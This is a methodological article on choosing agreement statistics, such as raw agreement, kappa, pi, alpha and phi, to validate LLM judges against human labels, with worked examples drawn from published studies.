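# Choosing agreement statistics for validating AI evaluators

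## What is compared when an AI judge is checked against people

An AI judge is a model, almost always a large language model, that grades the outputs of other models. It receives a prompt, another model's response and grading instructions, and it returns a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It caught on because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference answer, are a poor guide to the quality of open-ended responses.

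Developers use judges mainly to compare models. They run the same prompts through several models, have the judge label every response, and calculate how often each model completes the task, breaks a safety policy or refuses a harmless request. Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that these rates inform experiments on training methods, assessments of capability and decisions about release. A bad enough judge can therefore lead developers to release the wrong model.

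Hence the check against people. Human graders label a sample of the outputs, and their verdicts become the reference labels. The judge grades the same sample, the validation set, and a statistic sums up how well the two sets of verdicts match. Many researchers skip this step. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, went through 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used a judge before 2023. In 2025 46% did, slightly more than used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers reported checking the judge against people. (Yang and colleagues extracted these facts with language models. On a sample of 90 papers, human readers agreed with the extraction about whether such a check took place 89% of the time, so the figures are approximate.)

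### Kinds of verdict

The simplest verdict is binary. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, the label is "yes" if an answer is correct and "no" otherwise. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers, and the judge matched the final human label on 92.67% of them. Much rubric grading is also binary, since a rubric often splits one broad judgement into many criteria that a response either meets or does not.

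An ordinal score has a few ranked levels. One of the judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scores "structure" on five levels. On 135 examples, it matched the experts' level exactly only 66.7% of the time, but it came within one level 98.5% of the time. Whether it is a good judge depends on how much a one-level error should count against it.

Exact matches are nearly meaningless for continuous scores. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 responses from 0 to 100 and compared the results with the average of nine human scores. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, was off by 27.7 points on average and scored 23 points too high overall. A correlation would not reflect this upward bias, because adding the same number of points to every score does not change the correlation.

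A judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one. MT-Bench, the most common test set for judges, contains 2,391 such comparisons in which human experts chose response A, response B or a tie. RewardBench, another test set, has no ties. Each of its 2,981 pairs contains one chosen and one rejected response. Both figures come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on these sets.

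Finally, some judges may answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that a judge typically abstains because the response lacks the evidence, while a human annotator abstains because the criterion itself is unclear for that item. There is no obvious way to score such items. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a study of agent evaluation, counted every "ambiguous" case as agreement with the judge, which can only raise the reported agreement.

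### The two-by-two table

For binary verdicts, four counts contain all the information a validation set gives about agreement. The positive class is usually the one the developers are looking for. An item is a true positive (TP) if the judge's verdict and the reference label are both positive, and a true negative (TN) if both are negative. It is a false positive (FP) if only the judge's verdict is positive, and a false negative (FN) if only the reference label is positive.

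Collot and colleagues describe a real case, using proprietary data, in which a team had to choose between two judges of safety violations. The validation set had 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations.

| Reference label | A: violation | A: no violation | B: violation | B: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation (83) | 63 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 47 (TP) | 36 (FN) |
| No violation (917) | 133 (FP) | 784 (TN) | 69 (FP) | 848 (TN) |
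| Total (1,000) | 196 | 804 | 116 | 884 |

Prevalence (π) is the share of items whose reference label is positive, and the judge's positive rate (π̂) is the share that the judge calls positive. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly positive items that the judge calls positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it calls negative. Raw agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all items on which the judge and the reference label match.

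| Quantity | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence π | (TP + FN) / N | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Judge's positive rate π̂ | (TP + FP) / N | 0.196 | 0.116 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.759 | 0.566 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.855 | 0.925 |
| Raw agreement | (TP + TN) / N | 0.847 | 0.895 |

Judge A has a specificity of 85.5%, but because 917 of the responses are harmless, it raises 133 false alarms, about twice its 63 correct detections. A team that counted A's verdicts would report a violation rate of 19.6% when the true rate is 8.3%. Judge B overcounts much less, at 11.6%, but it misses 36 of the 83 violations. A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, and which judge scores better depends on which of the common statistics is used.

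A single agreement figure can hide how a judge fails. In one validation sample for *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, the judge classified whether each response described its own method faithfully. It matched the researchers' labels on 102 of 105 responses by calling every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. If inaccuracy is the positive class, the judge has perfect specificity and zero sensitivity.

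### Single outputs and whole systems

So far the comparison has been at the item level, where the question is whether the judge gives the right verdict on a given response. But most people who use a judge want to know which model is better, which is a system-level question. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which deals with search engines, separates the two checks. One can measure how often the judge and humans agree on individual labels, or rank the systems by each set of labels and compare the two rankings.

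Ranking systems requires aggregating the judgments of individual items. Binary verdicts and scores can be averaged for each system. For pairwise verdicts, researchers can fit a strength s to each system. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes a standard model, in which system i beats system j with probability exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)). Sorting the systems by strength gives the judge's ranking, which researchers can compare with the human ranking using a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ. This is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

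A judge can do well at one level and poorly at the other. Random errors on single items tend to cancel when there are thousands of items. Even judge A, which overcounts violations, may rank models correctly if it overcounts by about the same amount for each model. But a judge that is right on most items can still rank one model too high if it favours that model's outputs, and adding more items will not correct this.

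*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used five judges' verdicts on 4,000 pairwise contests to rank nine systems, and compared each judge's ranking with the one from human votes. Two judges reached a τ of 0.889, two reached 0.667 and one reached 0.167. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so if no systems tied, the best two judges each ordered 2 pairs differently from people, the middle two 6, and the worst 15. With only nine systems, though, the rankings alone could not show whether a judge's errors were systematic, because every judge's τ was within the range that purely random errors would produce at its rate of disagreement. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* cautions that a judge with a high rank correlation may still be unable to separate strong systems that differ only slightly, which is often the comparison that matters.

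Rubrics add a level below the item, the individual criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria, where the judge's chance-corrected agreement is 0.9 on an easy, common criterion and 0.2 on a hard, rare one. (Chance-corrected agreement is rescaled so that 0 is the agreement that label frequencies alone would produce.) Averaging the two criteria gives 0.55, while pooling all the decisions gives a figure close to 0.9. An agreement figure for a rubric is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states the level at which it was calculated.

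### A judge's consistency with itself

Researchers sometimes offer a different kind of evidence, that the judge gives the same verdict when they ask it again. Norman and colleagues call this test-retest reliability. It measures stability, but a perfectly stable judge can still be useless. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict each time the same comparison was repeated.

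Experiments show that a judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased or agree poorly with people. In the experiments of Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, near the maximum. But when it saw each pair in both orders, the share of wins for the response in first position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a judge with no position preference. Tiwari's two judges gave the same score three times in a row on 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, yet their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Those two judges were small and by now old models grading the output of an even smaller one, so the correlations don't indicate how well current judges can do.

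Stability can't be assumed either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that its most consistent judge on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Norman and colleagues found much higher figures, but they ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They cite earlier work in which the rate of repeated verdicts fell from above 95% at temperature 0 to as low as 70% at temperature 1, so the setting may explain part of the gap. Stability is worth checking because a judge whose verdicts vary between runs cannot match a fixed set of human labels every time, but checking it doesn't replace the comparison with people.

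Agreement between AI judges also doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, they agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness must come from the low agreement among the annotators.

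### Which statistics researchers report

There is no settled practice here. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on judges and similar evaluators, and recorded what kind of verdict each one used and which statistics it reported. Sorted by their labels, the papers look like this:

| Main category | Papers | What they tend to report |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | 11 | Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlations, often several together |
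| Pairwise preferences | 7 | Agreement, accuracy, F1 or win rate |
| Binary verdicts | 3 | Agreement or classifier measures; in one case, correlations of totals |
| Panels of judges | 2 | Varies with the task |
| Categories and grades | 1 | Cohen's kappa for categories, Spearman for grades |

(F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. Cohen's kappa is another chance-corrected coefficient.)

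The choice of statistic follows the kind of verdict, but the treatment of ties, refusals and abstentions doesn't seem to follow any rule. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, researchers sometimes exclude these cases and sometimes fold them into one of the ordinary labels, and they almost never report this as a deliberate choice. The original MT-Bench paper is an exception, since it reports agreement both with and without ties. RAGAS, a tool for grading answers that draw on retrieved documents, is more typical. Its prompts mention "insufficient information", but its reported results have no separate category for that outcome.

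The audit is good evidence that practice varies, but weaker evidence of how common each practice is today. Rao and Callison-Burch do not explain how they chose the 24 papers or report how many leave tie handling unstated, and 21 of the papers date from 2023 or 2024.

In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026), the choice of statistic determined whether three of the four AI judges passed validation. The judges graded whether humanitarian reports contained certain kinds of information. Under the study's plan, written before any human labelling, a judge would be accepted if "agreement" reached 0.7 on 100 items, but the plan did not name the statistic. Kumar reported both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa. All four judges passed on raw agreement, with scores from 0.79 to 0.91, but only one passed on kappa, where scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The sample is small and Kumar was the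 only annotator, but both statistics were calculated from the same verdicts and labels, so the difference came from the formula.

Researchers disagree about which formula should decide such cases. The argument for raw agreement, the share of matching verdicts, is that everyone understands it, and even Collot and colleagues accept it for pairwise comparisons, where the classes are balanced. Norman and colleagues want a chance-corrected coefficient as the main figure, because raw agreement includes matches that chance alone would produce. Collot and colleagues consider chance irrelevant once the reference labels are treated as the truth, and would choose judges by sensitivity and specificity together. Those who favour rank correlations care less about exact matches than about whether the judge puts the outputs, or the models that produced them, in the same order as people do.

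## The case for raw agreement

Raw agreement is the oldest and simplest of these statistics, and researchers still use it widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies that used AI judges and lists the agreement rate among the commonly reported measures, along with Cohen's kappa and correlations.

The main advantage of raw agreement is that anyone can understand it. *GuessArena* (2025), a benchmark of specialist knowledge and reasoning, reports that its judge, GPT-4o, matched human annotators on 92.33% of 1,200 items. That is 1,108 matches and 92 mismatches, so anyone using this judge on similar material can expect it to disagree with a human annotator about once in 13 verdicts. The sampling error is just as easy to calculate (about 1.5 percentage points either way). A reader can't convert a kappa of 0.8 into a rate of disagreement without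 also knowing how often each label occurs.

Whether 92% is good depends on how hard the items are. One way to gauge that is to have two people label the same items and see how often they agree. Their agreement is also a percentage, so it can be compared directly with the judge's.

### How often people agree with each other

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used this comparison to argue that a strong model could stand in for human graders. They wrote 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, coding and mathematics, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, from the small LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of anonymous answers for at least 20 questions, which gave about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 then judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers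 counted a win only if it preferred the same answer both times.

They defined agreement as the probability that two different graders, picked at random, give the same verdict on a random question. Without ties, two graders who flipped coins would agree 50% of the time. The actual figures were much higher:

| Verdicts compared, without ties | First question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% (859 votes) | 85% (864 votes) |
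| Two people | 81% (479 votes) | 82% (474 votes) |
| A person and the majority of people | 90% (631 votes) | 91% (629 votes) |

A larger test used about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with the visitor on 87% of votes, excluding ties. Because visitors ask their own questions, this test has no human–human agreement rate to compare with the 87%.

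The data support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but they don't show that it agrees more often. Even if every vote were independent, the 4-point gap on the first question would be less than twice its standard error of 2.2 points. The two percentages also come from different pairs of answers, because a pair is excluded whenever either side calls a tie. With ties counted, both percentages fall to the sixties.

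Even if this gap is real, it does not mean the judge is better than people at the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people. Suppose that on every question a share q of people prefers the more popular of two answers. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a judge that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability q. For q = 0.9, people agree with each other 82% of the time and the judge agrees with them 90%.

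The last row of the table measures that ceiling directly. No judge could match individual voters more often than the majority verdict, which matched them 90% or 91% of the time. At 85%, GPT-4 could replace one graduate student on these questions, but not a panel of them.

Some of the human votes were not very firm. People whose vote differed from GPT-4's verdict were shown GPT-4's explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 had been right, because people may defer to any fluent explanation.

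The percentage also depends on which models are in the test. GPT-4's agreement with people was about 70% when two models had similar win rates and close to 100% when one was far better. A researcher could therefore raise a judge's score just by adding weak models. Agreement between people on the same pairs would presumably rise too, which is a good reason to report both figures and to distrust a judge's percentage from someone else's test set.

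### What newer judges score

On MT-Bench, newer judges have not got past GPT-4's level. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026, and these matched the human verdict on 78.8% to 85.1% of the comparisons that people had not called a tie. (The 2023 figures also leave out the judge's own ties, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable.)

Judges have improved more than their MT-Bench scores reflect. The same 21 models scored between 64.5% and 96.4% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than 2 points apart on MT-Bench (83.2% and 84.9%) but almost 30 points apart on JudgeBench (66.7% and 96.4%). The likely reason is that people's own disagreements cap MT-Bench scores near 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one. A team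 choosing between two strong judges will learn little from raw agreement on data like MT-Bench, and more from items with a definite right answer.

### Benchmarks with one right answer

Benchmarks of the second kind nearly always report raw agreement, under the name "accuracy". RewardBench, the best-known example, was designed for reward models, which score responses during the training of other models, but it also works for judges. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the chosen response to the rejected one.

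Accuracy suits this format because most of the usual complaints about it don't apply. There are no ties, and the only possible error is preferring the rejected response, so nobody has to weigh missed detections against false alarms. If the order of the two responses is random, each position is equally likely to be correct, so a judge that guesses or always picks the first response scores 50%.

Chance correction changes very little here, because kappa is roughly twice the accuracy minus 1 when both positions are equally common. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 had an accuracy of 94.4%, which gives a kappa of 0.888 by this rule, compared with the reported 0.886. The rule comes within 0.05 of the reported kappa for all 21 judges.

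All this depends on randomizing the order of the responses. Norman and colleagues point out that one standard way of loading RewardBench puts the chosen response first in every pair. Kappa is then 0 for every judge, however good, because the correct label never varies. Accuracy fails in the opposite direction, since a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%.

The guessing score also changes with the number of options. RewardBench 2 mostly asks for the best of four responses, so a judge that guesses scores 25%. An accuracy of 70% is therefore 20 points above guessing on RewardBench but 45 points above it on RewardBench 2. An accuracy figure should come with the guessing score, as in the tables of Zheng and colleagues.

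### The argument against correcting for chance

Outside such balanced benchmarks, defenders of raw agreement answer the complaint that it includes lucky matches by arguing that the standard coefficients don't measure luck either.

Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha all estimate chance agreement from how often the raters use each label. If there are two labels and both raters give the more common one to 90% of the items, the estimate is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, however easy or hard the items are.

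Chance agreement calculated from the distribution of labels would be correct if raters picked their labels at random. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that real raters look at the item and guess only when they can't tell. If so, chance agreement should depend on how hard the items are, not on how unevenly the labels are distributed.

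They tested this with a task in which they knew the right answers. More than 300 people in 53 cities looked at bars on a screen and picked the longest. The two longest bars differed by one to eight pixels, to vary the difficulty. The researchers assembled 384 artificial rating sessions of 100 items each from 9,950 pairs of these ratings. The sessions varied in difficulty, in the number of categories (two to eight) and in the distribution of the right answers (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1).

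To find out how much of the agreement was luck, they looked at the errors. Two people who are both guessing between two bars will agree on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one. Lucky agreement should therefore be twice the share of items on which both people made the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues subtracted this from the observed agreement and called the remainder the true reliability. Then they checked how well seven statistics tracked it:

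| Statistic | Average | Average error | Variance in true reliability explained | Average at 50–50 | Average at 99–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.555 | – | – | 0.550 | 0.560 |
| Raw agreement | 0.685 | 0.130 | 84% | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Gwet's AC₁ | 0.600 | 0.093 | 72% | 0.592 | 0.619 |
| Bennett's S | 0.556 | 0.096 | 69% | 0.560 | 0.561 |
| Perreault and Leigh's I_r | 0.726 | 0.180 | 60% | 0.732 | 0.723 |
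| Cohen's kappa | 0.240 | 0.324 | 31% | 0.372 | 0.044 |

(Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha were almost identical to kappa. The other three coefficients base their estimate of chance wholly or partly on the number of categories.)

Raw agreement followed true reliability most closely, though it was 13 points too high on average. AC₁ and S had smaller errors. Kappa followed reliability least closely and had the largest error because its estimate of chance agreement averaged 57%, when the measured figure was 13%. Measured chance agreement rose from 2% on the easiest items to 38% on the hardest, while kappa's estimate fell from 63% to 51%.

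This result is weaker evidence against kappa than it looks, because the test favoured raw agreement from the start. The "true reliability" is raw agreement minus a correction, so the two were bound to move together to some extent, and the 13-point excess is the average size of the correction. Anyone who defines reliability differently will not accept this as the target.

The 99–1 sessions show why one might think so. Two people would have a true reliability of 0.56 if each were right on 78% of the items, since 0.78² − 0.22² = 0.56. In a session of 100 items with only one from the rare class, if both classes are equally hard, each person will apply the rare label about 22 times, and at most one of those labels will be right. These ratings would be almost worthless to anyone who needed to find the rare items, which is clear from the kappa of 0.04 but not from the raw agreement of 69%.

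There is another problem with carrying the result over to AI judges. The people in the experiment had no idea how often each answer was correct, so they had no reason to lean towards the common one. An AI judge may well lean that way, for example by calling nearly everything harmless, and this is the failure that worries critics of raw agreement most. Zhao and colleagues leave raters with such expectations, and machine raters, to future studies. They also acknowledge that judging the length of bars doesn't represent every rating task, and they ask for replications. (The 384 sessions are not independent evidence either, since each pair of ratings appears in them about four times on average.)

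Kappa calculates "chance agreement" from label frequencies, and the result was far off in the one setting where researchers could compare it with actual lucky agreement. There may be good reasons to prefer kappa when one class is rare, but I don't think the claim that it removes lucky matches is one of them.

### A judge that never reports a violation

The main objection to raw agreement is that it can favor a judge that detects nothing, and this objection doesn't depend on any theory of guessing. In the Meta example, 83 of the 1,000 responses were violations, so a judge that always answered "no violation" would agree with the reference labels on 91.7% of the responses. Judge B scores 89.5% and judge A 84.7%, so a team that went by raw agreement alone would pick the judge that always answers "no violation" over both.

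Comparing the judge with people may not reveal that it never flags anything. Suppose two annotators each flag 83 of the 1,000 responses, but only 42 of these are the same responses. They agree with each other on 91.8% of the responses. The judge that never flags anything agrees with each annotator on 91.7%, so it appears to be as good as a person. This problem doesn't arise in MT-Bench because neither position in a pair is rare.

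Defenders of raw agreement can reply that the problem is reporting the percentage by itself. If a paper also reports the score an evaluator would get by always giving the most common label, readers can see that A and B both fall below it. They can also judge a figure like 92.33%, which is excellent when two labels are equally common but barely better than that baseline when 92% of the items have the same label.

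Class counts repair the rest. Write a for raw agreement, with π for prevalence, π̂ for the judge's positive rate and N for the number of items, as before. The number of true positives is then

TP = N × (a + π + π̂ − 1) / 2.

For judge A this gives 1,000 × (0.847 + 0.083 + 0.196 − 1) / 2 = 63, which matches the count in the original table, and the other three cells follow by subtraction. For the judge that never reports a violation it gives 0. If a paper reports raw agreement, these two shares and the sample size, readers can therefore reconstruct the full table and calculate any other binary statistic from it.

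This works as long as somebody reads the extra numbers. But many teams try dozens of judge prompts and let a script keep the one with the highest score. If that score is raw agreement and violations are rare, the script will still pick a prompt that finds no violations instead of judge A or judge B.

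## The case for correcting agreement for chance

Picking prompts by Cohen's kappa would avoid this mistake. On the Meta data, kappa is 0.42 for judge B, 0.38 for judge A and 0 for the judge that never reports a violation. Much of the case for chance-corrected coefficients is that a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the responses will score about 0, however common one of the labels is.

### Cohen's kappa step by step

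Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table of 100 items with 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 30 true negatives. The humans called 50 items positive and the judge called 60 positive.

The observed agreement, p_o, is the raw agreement: (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70.

The expected agreement, p_e, is what the judge would reach if it still called 60% of the items positive but handed out its verdicts without looking at them. It would then match the humans on 60% of the 50 positive items (30 matches) and on 40% of the 50 negative items (20 matches), so p_e is 0.50. In general,

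p_e = π × π̂ + (1 − π) × (1 − π̂).

Kappa compares the judge's gain over this baseline with the largest possible gain:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The judge therefore achieved 40% of the possible improvement over random verdicts with the same label frequencies, a baseline unfortunately called "chance". This interpretation doesn't assume that anyone guessed, so it holds even though kappa poorly estimated actual lucky agreement in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

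### Other baselines

Several coefficients use the same formula with a different p_e. These are their values on the same table:

| Coefficient | How random verdicts would be distributed | p_e | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | Evenly over the categories | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Cohen's kappa | By each rater's own label frequencies | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Scott's pi | By the pooled frequencies of both raters (55% positive) | 0.505 | 0.394 |

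S did well in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), point out that anyone can raise it by adding categories that nobody uses. Here an unused third label would lower p_e from 1/2 to 1/3 and raise S from 0.40 to 0.55 without changing any verdicts.

With two labels, pi's expected agreement exceeds kappa's by (π − π̂)² / 2, so pi is never larger than kappa. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) switched from kappa to pi for this reason. When a judge uses the labels in different proportions from people, kappa's expected agreement falls, which raises kappa and partly hides a difference it is supposed to measure. The effect is usually small. Even for judge A, which greatly overcounts violations, pi is 0.36 and kappa is 0.38.

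Fleiss' kappa extends chance correction to more than two raters. Its observed agreement is the share of matching pairs among all pairs of ratings of the same item, and its expected agreement is calculated from the pooled label frequencies. Artstein and Poesio note that, despite its name, it generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. If a paper reports only "kappa" for several raters, the chance baseline could therefore be either Scott's or Cohen's.

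### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. If ratings of the same item differ as much, on average, as ratings drawn at random, alpha is 0.

The user chooses the distance to suit the scale. *Rating Roulette* describes the usual three:

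- **Nominal:** 0 if the ratings are the same and 1 if they differ. This suits labels with no order.
- **Interval:** the squared difference, so that a score of 2 is nine times as far from 5 as it is from 3.
- **Ordinal:** the squared number of ratings that lie between the two levels, counting half of the ratings at each end.

Users may not expect the ordinal distance to depend on how many ratings fall at each level. Suppose 100 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 contain two 1s, two 2s, six 3s, forty 4s and fifty 5s. The distance between 1 and 2 is then 2² = 4, while the distance between 4 and 5 is 45² = 2,025. A disagreement between 4 and 5 therefore counts about 500 times as much as one between 1 and 2, whereas the interval distance counts them the same.

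Because alpha works with pairs of ratings, it can handle missing ratings and any number of raters. An item with three ratings supplies three pairs, an item with two supplies one, and an item with a single rating drops out. This is convenient for MT-Bench, where each comparison has between zero and five human votes. *Rating Roulette* used the 761 comparisons that had at least two. Alpha doesn't correct for bias in which ratings are missing, though. If annotators skip the hard items, it measures agreement only on the easier ones.

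A common mistake is to add the judge to the human raters and report one alpha for the whole group. With three people and one judge, each item has six pairs of ratings, and three of them don't involve the judge. High agreement among the people can therefore mask a poor judge. *Rating Roulette* avoids this in its comparisons on summaries by counting only pairs from different groups of raters, such as one judge and one expert.

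On binary verdicts, alpha and Fleiss' kappa (κ_F) are almost the same number. For N items with R ratings each, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation:

α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (N × R).

The expected disagreement in alpha, D_e, is based on drawing two ratings at random without replacement. It therefore equals (1 − P_e) × NR / (NR − 1), where P_e is the expected agreement in Fleiss' kappa, N is the number of items and R is the number of raters. Substituting this into the formula for alpha gives α = κ_F + (1 − κ_F) / (NR). If κ_F is 0.6 for 100 items and three raters, alpha is only 0.0013 higher, so reporting both statistics does not provide two separate pieces of evidence.

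### Weighted kappa for scores from 1 to 5

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike, which makes little sense for graded scores. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa for such scores. Like alpha, weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average expected penalty, but it calculates the expected penalty from each rater's own label frequencies.

In this invented example, two judges score ten responses:

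| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge D | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both judges match the human score on six responses and use every score twice. C's four errors are each off by one level, but D gives a 5 to one of the worst responses and a 1 to one of the best.

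| Penalty for a mismatch | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all (ordinary kappa) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Number of levels (linear weights) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Number of levels squared (quadratic weights) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The last row follows from the squared errors, which average 0.4 for C and 4.0 for D. Random scores with these frequencies would also average 4.0, so D is no better than random by this measure. Alpha with interval distance gives almost the same answers, 0.91 for C and 0.05 for D.

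Depending on the weights, C's score ranges from 0.50 to 0.90 on the same verdicts. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the paper names the weights. The weights should reflect how much worse a two-level error is than a one-level error for the purpose at hand.

### Phi and its gap from kappa

Phi, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between two binary variables:

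φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)).

On the table of 100 items it is 1,000 / √6,000,000, or 0.408, just above the kappa of 0.400. (On binary verdicts the usual rank correlations give this same number.)

Kappa can never be further from 0 than phi. To see why, write

- D = TP × TN − FP × FN
- U = (TP + FN)(TN + FN)
- V = (TP + FP)(TN + FP).

Multiplying the top and bottom of kappa by N² gives κ = 2D / (U + V), while φ = D / √(UV). The square (√U − √V)² can't be negative, so (U + V)/2 is at least √(UV). These are the denominators of κ and φ when both numerators are D, so |κ| ≤ |φ|.

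Unless kappa and phi are both 0, they are equal only when U = V. Dividing by N² gives π(1 − π̂) = π̂(1 − π), which holds only if π = π̂, meaning the judge and the humans have the same positive rate.

On the Meta data, judge A scores slightly higher than judge B on phi (0.427 to 0.423) but lower on kappa (0.379 to 0.416), because A's positive rate is further from the true rate. A team that wants to estimate the violation rate has a reason to care about this mismatch, but a team that will have people review every flagged response may not.

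Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa because its gap from phi reveals such a mismatch. It does, but the ratio of kappa to phi depends only on π and π̂, so a paper could report those two rates instead. The rates would also show the direction of the mismatch, which neither coefficient can show because both stay the same if the false positive and false negative counts are swapped. For that reason, Rao and Callison-Burch also ask for the full two-by-two table.

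When a judge gives every item the same verdict, kappa is 0 but phi is undefined because its denominator is 0. Rao and Callison-Burch advise marking such cases as not applicable, with their counts, because software that silently drops them removes some of the worst results.

### What the correction is for

Artstein and Poesio make the classic argument for chance-corrected coefficients, which is that the same percentage agreement can mean different things in two studies. The agreement expected from random labels depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is. If 95% of items belong to one category, for instance, two annotators labeling at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

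Thakur and colleagues tested this on AI judges. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions. Eleven models and two simple string-matching rules then graded the answers against a list of correct ones. The team chose an easy task so that human disagreement would not confuse the results. On a sample of 1,200 answers, individual human graders matched the majority of the three 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.96.

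Most of the judges scored well on raw agreement. Llama 3 8B matched people on well over 80% of the answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance, was only about 0.59. Pi was the better indicator of the judge's reliability, because the judge was too lenient with all nine models, overstating their scores by 13 points on average and by 26 in one case.

Correcting for chance also changes the order at the bottom of the table. Gemma 2B, a very small model, had higher raw agreement than a rule that accepts only exact matches with a listed answer, but it had the lowest pi of all. Gemma accepted about 72% of the answers, close to the human rate of 70%, so random verdicts in those proportions would often match the human verdicts. The rule accepted only 41%, so it would match them less often by chance.

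A real advantage of raw agreement is that it limits the error in a model's score at any prevalence. That error is |FP − FN| / N, which can't exceed (FP + FN) / N, the share of mismatches. At 90% agreement, the judge's score for a model is therefore at most 10 points off the human score. Thakur and colleagues write that judges with more than 90% agreement can still be more than 10 points off, but this is possible only if the 90% is an average over several models.

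They also found that scores stayed within 5 points of the human score when pi was above 0.80, but this is partly because a pi of 0.80 is a stricter requirement than 90% raw agreement. When 70% of answers are correct, 90% raw agreement corresponds to a pi of about 0.76. Pi can rank judges differently from raw agreement only when the judges use the labels in different proportions, because with fixed label frequencies it is a linear rescaling of raw agreement.

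(One of the appendices of *Judging the Judges* prints the formula for Cohen's kappa under the name of Scott's pi. The two would be close for most of these judges, so the conclusions probably don't depend on which one Thakur and colleagues calculated.)

Evaluators without a high pi still ranked the nine models accurately. A rule that accepted any answer containing a listed answer had a pi of 0.64, and Mistral 7B had 0.66. Their rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.99 and 0.98, while GPT-4 Turbo, with a pi of 0.87, reached 0.98. The rule scored every model 10 to 22 points too low and Mistral 5 to 18 points too high, but these errors were consistent enough across models to leave the order nearly unchanged.

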